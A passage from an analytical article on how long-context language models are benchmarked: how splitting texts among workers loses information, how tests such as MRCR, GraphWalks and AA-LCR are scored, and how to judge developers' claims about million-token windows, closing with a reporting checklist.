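The *task* factor is the best score anyone could reach from perfect notes on each piece, as a share of the ideal score. The *merging* factor is the share of that best score that the system's merging step reaches with perfect notes. The *reading* factor is the share of the merging step's score that remains when the notes contain the workers' real mistakes. If the factors are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, multiplying them shows that the system keeps about 77% of the ideal score. Better models can improve merging and reading, but only a different way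 of splitting the text or writing the notes can improve the *task* factor.

Splitting works when each piece can be handled independently and the results can be merged without loss. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find, say, the second-smallest number in a long list. If one piece contains 3, 8 and 9 and the other 5, 6 and 7, the answer is 5. Workers that return only the second-smallest number from each piece would send back 8 and 6 and lose the answer, so they need to return the two smallest, which gives 3, 8, 5 and 6. Counting late deliveries among 400 complaints is even easier, because the counts from each piece can be added together.

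Splitting loses information when the meaning of one passage depends on another far away. In another task, the model reads a long script in which one character's name is hidden and must identify that character. One scene might show that the character has a brother, and a much later scene might show that only the doctor has one. A worker that reads only one of these scenes can't identify the character and may leave out the detail because its relevance isn't clear from that scene alone. Splitting did worse than reading the text in one pass on this task, but matched or beat it on the other five. The experiments used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, so newer models may write better notes.

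Information can also be lost because nobody knows in advance what will matter. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that tosses a coin many times and keeps only a summary of limited size. If it later needs the result of one particular toss, the summary may not contain it. They propose keeping the full record and letting the agent look things up. That works for a numbered toss, but an agent reading a novel would have to recognize that an earlier scene has taken on a new meaning before looking it up.

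Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting a text must work better than reading it in one pass once the text is long enough. Their proof assumes that the loss from reading in one pass grows faster than the text's length, while the loss from splitting grows at most in proportion to it. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score a model achieves. By that measure, GPT-5.4's loss on Oolong rose from 0.33 at 10,000 tokens to 0.74 at 320,000. The loss little more than doubled while the text became 32 times as long, so the assumption doesn't hold there, and the proof doesn't establish which approach will work better.

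### What to report

A tester who allows tools should run the same questions with the full text in one pass (if it fits), with code only, and with both code and calls to a model. If code alone does nearly as well as code with model calls, the test mostly requires bookkeeping rather than reading. If code alone does badly, as on Oolong, the task requires reading, and the gap between the one-pass score and the score with code and model calls shows how much splitting the text helps.

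The report should also include:

- every model in the system, including smaller ones that read the pieces
- the tools, whether agents can run code, and any limits on calls or time
- the total number of tokens processed, and the most that any one model held at once
- the average cost and the cost of the most expensive runs
- how many runs ended without a usable answer.

The two token figures can differ greatly. Each of Sandlund's agents holds at most 8,000 tokens, but together they have to read all 320,000 tokens of the longest texts, plus the messages they send each other.

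*Skip the Compressor* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends comparing methods at equal budgets, and the same should apply to models that search and split the text with tools. An RLM run on Oolong cost $0.43 on average, enough for GPT-5 to read the full text three times. A fair comparison would let GPT-5 answer after each reading and combine the three answers by taking the majority label or the median count.

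## Judging a developer's claim about a million-token model

Developers often support a claim about a million-token window with a single score from a test that may require only a few facts or use inputs much shorter than a million tokens.

### What developers published in 2026

The long-context section of Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has one test, GraphWalks, at 256,000 and a million tokens. The two models have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards. In the same section, the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 replaces GraphWalks with ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5.

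Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the agent's history can grow to the full million tokens and the work resembles what customers do. That resemblance is an advantage over GraphWalks. But the 87.6% score is an average over histories of all lengths, so it doesn't show how the model did when its window was nearly full. Much of the history also consists of the agent's own commands, code and results, and nobody has measured how much of that the agent needs to look back at. Groups of agents that shared the work reached a given score sooner than a single agent, and one of the two group setups also got the highest final score, so a long history in one window may not be the best way to do this work.

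Some claims are about a model and its tools together. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. Anthropic's example was a card game in which the model could save notes to files. The notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This is useful evidence about an agent that can save notes, but not that the model can read a million tokens in one pass.

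Speed figures are even weaker evidence of how well a model uses a long text. The Chinese developer MiniMax released its M3 model in June with a million-token window. It reported that M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at that length, which makes a full window cheaper to use. MiniMax adds that its faster method matched the standard one on "the vast majority of capabilities", but combining information from across a long text may have been one of the exceptions.

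Two smaller companies, Subquadratic and Mirendil, advertise the largest windows of the group.

| Model | Window | Test with long inputs | Input length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 1M | GraphWalks | 256K and 1M |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 1M | ProgramBench | Varies, up to 1M |
| Fern 0.1 (October) | 10M | Needle tests and multi-hop questions | 10M |
| SubQ Savant (December) | 4M | RULER | 4M |
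| SubQ Savant (December) | 4M | AA-LCR | About 100K |
| SubQ Savant (December) | 4M | LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million words |

### MRCR: copying the right reply

Google introduced Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR) with Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI later released an open version. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context* that the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing. Several of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular one of the responses, such as the second tapir poem, with a random string of characters in front of it.

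An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a standard Python function compares the answer with the right poem. If *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts, then:

score = 2*M* / *T*

A model that copies the first 600 characters of a 1,000-character poem and then stops gets 1,200/1,600, or 75%. A model that returns the wrong tapir poem usually gets a little credit too, because two poems on the same subject share some words. An average of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model found the right poem 60% of the time.

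A model can answer an MRCR question using little of the input. Suppose a 100,000-token conversation has 200 exchanges, each with a 10-token request and a 490-token reply, and the model has to find the second poem about tapirs. It needs that reply, and it has to check the earlier requests to confirm that the poem is the second. At most, it needs all 200 requests and one reply, which total 2,490 tokens, or about 2.5% of the input. The requests for tapir poems may be far apart, but they are easy to find because their wording is identical. The difficulty is in telling similar replies apart, and a model that can run code can avoid most of it by searching for the request.

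### GraphWalks: following links

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks with GPT-4.1 in 2025. It fills the input with a network, written as a long list of links from one point to another, with random characters as the points' names. In the "parents" task, the model must list every point that links directly to a given point. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it must list the points that are a certain number of links away from a given starting point.

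The score is F1, which penalizes both missing and extra names. If the answer has *A* names, the answer key has *K*, and *C* names appear in both, then:

F1 = 2*C* / (*A* + *K*)

Anthropic ran each of its models five times and took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
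| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| BFS, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

At 256,000 tokens, the parents task is saturated for the Claude models. In four of its five runs, Mythos 5 missed one name in one problem, and it made no mistakes in the fifth. The task still separates the models at a million tokens, where Opus 4.8 loses 16 points and Mythos 5 loses 2.5.

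That drop is fairly good evidence that length itself lowers scores. Finding a point's parents takes one step however large the network is, so unless larger networks also give each point more parents, most of what changes is the amount of text. In the BFS task, a longer input may also mean more points to trace, so Mythos 5's 12-point drop there could come from the extra text or the extra tracing.

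The comparison with GPT-5.5 is shakier, because Anthropic changed the test in two ways. It gives full marks for an empty answer when the correct answer is empty, which the published scoring counts as zero. It also reworded the BFS question to specify points at exactly the stated distance, because the original could mean "up to" that distance. That ambiguity can lower a score considerably. Suppose a point links to two others, those lead to four more, and those lead to eight more. The correct answer for a distance of exactly three links is the last eight points. A model that lists all 14 points within three links scores 16/22, or 73%, even if it reads every link correctly. Unless OpenAI made the same changes, some of GPT-5.5's deficit may come from the scoring and the wording.

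Customers can't repeat the million-token runs either, because the inputs are slightly too long to submit. Anthropic notes that these problems exceed the one-million-token limit of its public service. The scores are still informative about the model.

How much evidence a GraphWalks task needs depends on whether text the model only has to rule out counts as evidence. If a point has five parents and each link takes 20 tokens, the links that supply the answer total 100 tokens. But any other line could name a sixth parent, so the model must check the whole text to be sure the list is complete. By that strict standard, scope is close to 100% of the input. The parents task is still much easier than a count over customer complaints, because lines without the point's name contribute nothing to the answer and a plain text search would find every parent. In the BFS task, the model learns which names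 to look for only as it goes along, so BFS tests reasoning depth better than it tests aggregation.

### AA-LCR: questions about sets of documents

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed AA-LCR, short for Long Context Reasoning, to resemble office work. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of real documents, such as company reports, legal papers and government consultations. The sets average 99,000 tokens each. Students wrote the questions, each of which had to draw on several documents and be hard enough that three older or smaller models got it wrong. People who tried the questions typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, and at least one person answered each question correctly.

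The questions are realistic, but most of them probably need little evidence. Sixty-three are about companies, and their document sets average about six documents and 92,000 tokens. A question that compares two figures from each document, at 50 tokens per figure, would need 600 tokens, or 0.65% of the input, which is almost exactly the median scope that Qin and colleagues found in LURCH. The consultation sets have 20 documents each, and a question about the balance of opinion across all of them could need far more. Finding the evidence is moderately hard, because Artificial Analysis required answers that the documents don't state directly.

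AA-LCR also has less room left to separate the best models. The best score in August 2025 was 69%, for OpenAI's o3. Subquadratic's December 2026 announcement lists 84.5% for its own model, 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna, 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 72.3% for Gemini Hydrogen. With only 100 questions, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the top four are practically tied.

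Artificial Analysis no longer includes AA-LCR in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The November 2026 version combines nine other tests, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

The next table rates all three tests. "Spread" is dispersion as the 2026 formula defines it, counting only the passages that supply the answer. "Difficulty of finding" is dispersion in the 2024 sense.

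| Test | Scope | Spread | Difficulty of finding | Reasoning depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR | One reply and the earlier requests, up to about 2.5% of the input | Often high | Moderate: the requests match exactly, but the replies are easy to confuse | Low |
| GraphWalks, parents | A few links to give the answer, the whole list to prove it complete | Near 1 | Low: the name matches exactly | Low |
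| GraphWalks, BFS | More links to give the answer, the whole list to prove it complete | Near 1 | Moderate: the names emerge one step at a time | Rises with the distance |
| AA-LCR | Usually around 1% of the input, sometimes much more | Usually high | Moderate to high | Several steps |

None of the three tests measures how well a model combines thousands of items into one answer. GraphWalks comes closest, but only because of what the model has to rule out.

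### SubQ Savant at 4 million tokens

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) claims that the model retrieves information reliably across its entire 4-million-token window and can reason over many documents or an entire codebase within it. Three scores on long inputs support these claims.

| Score | Length | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
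| 92.6% on RULER | 4M | Finding short facts anywhere in the window | How the model did on each task, including the two aggregation tasks |
| 84.5% on AA-LCR | About 100K, or 2.5% of the window | Combining a few facts from several documents | The same work with more or longer documents |
| 68% on LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million words | Hard questions on texts of mixed length | The score on the longest texts, and the score without the text |

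Savant's RULER score is impressive. By the 2024 rule, its effective length is at least 4 million tokens, over 30 times the longest input in the original study.

An average over 13 tasks can hide a serious weakness, though. If Savant scored 100% on the other 11 tasks, its average on the two aggregation tasks would be 52%. Such an uneven result is quite possible, since Sandlund's agents did well on one of those two tasks at 320,000 tokens and badly on the other. Subquadratic could show whether Savant has this weakness by publishing all 13 scores.

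In a standard model, each token can draw on every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the length. For each token, Savant selects a limited set of positions based on their content, and the computation per token stays the same at any length. This should suit retrieval, where few positions matter, but it may make counting thousands of items harder, since nearly every position matters. The RULER average can't show whether it does.

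The claim about reasoning rests on much shorter texts. The median text in LongBench v2 is about 72,000 tokens, under 2% of Savant's window. Savant should be able to read even the longest texts whole, so its score on those alone would be useful. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers its 68% score to about 57%, and some of those correct answers may come from memory rather than the text.

Subquadratic doesn't report other models' scores on RULER or LongBench v2, so neither figure shows that Savant beats them. On Fin-RATE, a test of financial work, Savant scored 52.2%, well behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64.8%, although the two are close on AA-LCR.

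Suitable tests exist for this length. Oolong's synthetic inputs go up to 4 million tokens, and one of CorpusQA's sets averages 3.7 million. Savant is also fast enough to be tested on them. It takes 45 seconds to begin an answer at 4 million tokens, so running all 400 Oolong questions of that length one after another would take five hours plus the time spent writing the answers.

### Fern at 10 million tokens

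Fern 0.1 comes from Mirendil, a startup that builds AI systems for AI research. Mirendil (2026) says the model's 10-million-token window is enough for days of an agent's work. 杨 (2026) writes in a Chinese news article, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, that the window holds nearly 500,000 lines of code.

At 10 million tokens, Mirendil reports scores of 100% on single needles, 90% on multi-key retrieval, where the model must pick the right needle among similar ones, and 45% on multi-hop questions, which require joining facts from different places. Mirendil deserves credit for testing at the full advertised length and for giving separate scores. Their average, 78%, would hide how badly the model did on multi-hop questions, the hardest of the three.

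All three tasks need very little evidence. Even a multi-hop question that needed 300 tokens would use only 0.03% of a million-token input. There are also no short-text scores for comparison. If Fern answers 50% of similar multi-hop questions correctly on 4,000 tokens, the longer input lowers its score by only five points. If it answers 90% correctly, the longer input halves its score. Both results are plausible for an early version that, according to 杨, had only a short round of training after the main one.

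If a model gets each fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a user who needs ten facts would get all of them right only about 35% of the time.

Some of the intended uses go well beyond what these tests cover. 杨's list includes debugging from logs, working on very large bodies of code, and auditing training data for duplicates. Finding an error message in a log is close to a needle test, but finding all the duplicates in a dataset means comparing each item with every other. The model needs nearly the whole input as evidence, and no needle score shows whether Fern can do that. Mirendil treats RULER as a basic check and has promised complete long-context results. Until those are published, the figures support the claim that Fern can find a single distinctive fact in 10 million tokens and can usually pick the right one from among competing facts.

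### An independent leaderboard

In September 2025, Mai and Attia at Stanford University launched HELM Long Context to compare models on equal terms. It covers ten models from five developers, with context windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens, and uses 100 inputs for each of five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | How it is scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RULER SQuAD | Answer a question from one short passage among unrelated ones | Match with the answer text |
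| RULER HotPotQA | Answer a question that needs several short passages | Match with the answer text |
| ∞Bench En.MC | Answer a multiple-choice question about a novel's plot | Exact match |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | Summarize a novel's plot | Word overlap with a reference summary |
| OpenAI-MRCR | Reproduce one of several similar replies | Character overlap |

Before this, Amazon had published no long-context results for Nova Premier, which has a million-token window. It had published a needle test and one summarization task for two smaller Nova models, while Google had reported MRCR for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so buyers could not use those figures to compare the two companies' models. An independent leaderboard gives every model the same inputs and scoring, and it prevents developers from reporting only the tests on which their models do well.

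Mai and Attia's evaluation is still biased towards retrieval. They used two of RULER's 13 tasks, both of which depend on short passages, and left out the two aggregation tasks. Only their summarization tasks require most of the text, and word-overlap scores on those are weak evidence that a model used it.

The leaderboard's inputs are also too short to test a claim about a million tokens. Mai and Attia wanted benchmarks with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but set a limit of 128,000 so that every input would fit in every model's window. They counted by splitting the text at spaces, so the limit is 128,000 words, or about 170,000 tokens as models count them. That is under 2% of a 10-million-token window. With a sample of only 100 inputs, a score of 80% on one task also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

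### When a retrieval score is enough

Many people give models work that needs only a few facts. A lawyer wants the termination clause, and a programmer wants the place where a setting is defined in 500,000 lines of code. For them, Savant's 92.6% at 4 million tokens is nearly all they need to know, and a poor score on counting quiz questions would hardly matter. Goldman and colleagues concede this, but they object to treating such scores as evidence for work that needs much more of the text.

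A low retrieval score matters for any use of the model, because a model that can't find the relevant items can't combine them. Fern's 45% on multi-hop questions is a reason to doubt that it can handle harder tasks at that length. High scores are useful mainly to people who need retrieval, and even they should check how closely the test matches their documents. Searching a contract that contains five drafts of the same clause is more like multi-key retrieval than single-needle retrieval, and answering a question that shares no words with its answer is harder than either.

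People who need only a few facts may not need the full window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a question with a full window costs $8 before the model writes anything. If a search tool passes on only 2,000 tokens, the input costs less than two cents. The full window makes sense when a search is likely to miss the passage, or when someone has many questions about the same text. Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces each further question to about 16 cents.

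### A checklist for claims

A developer who claims that a model can use a million tokens should be able to supply five things:

1. **Length.** The score at the advertised length, with the number of questions, and scores at several shorter lengths. An average over all lengths isn't enough. The developer should also state how it counted tokens, and outsiders should be able to submit the same inputs.
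2. **Required evidence.** The amount of evidence that the questions need and its share of the input, with a separate score for each kind of task. At least one test should depend on most of the input, such as an exact count of items that the model has to judge.
3. **Tools.** Whether the model could search, run code, save notes or call copies of itself. If it could, the developer should also give the score without those tools, at least for inputs that fit in the window.
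4. **Output budget.** The limit on what the model could write, including its reasoning, and the share of questions it left unanswered. In the first AA-LCR results, o3 wrote over 100 times as much as Nova Premier, so comparing their scores alone would leave out a large difference in effort.
5. **Score against short text.** The score on the same task when the model gets only the evidence or, if the task needs the whole input, on a short version with fewer items. For multiple-choice tests, also the score without any text.

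Here is an invented claim that would pass: "On 400 questions that require an exact count over about 10,000 messages, the model scored 62% at 900,000 tokens, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens of output. It scored 85% with 100 messages, and left 3% of the long questions unanswered." A reader can tell what task the model did and how much its accuracy fell on the longer input. The drop combines the effects of greater length and more messages, which can't be separated when the whole text is evidence.

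Collecting such results is much cheaper than it used to be. Oolong uses each input for 25 questions, so 400 questions need only 16 inputs. At Fable 5.2's prices, processing 16 inputs of a million tokens costs $128, and reusing them at the discounted rate for the other 384 questions adds about $61. If the model writes 20,000 tokens per question at $40 per million, the answers cost another $320. The whole test would cost about $510, plus any charge for storing the text between questions.
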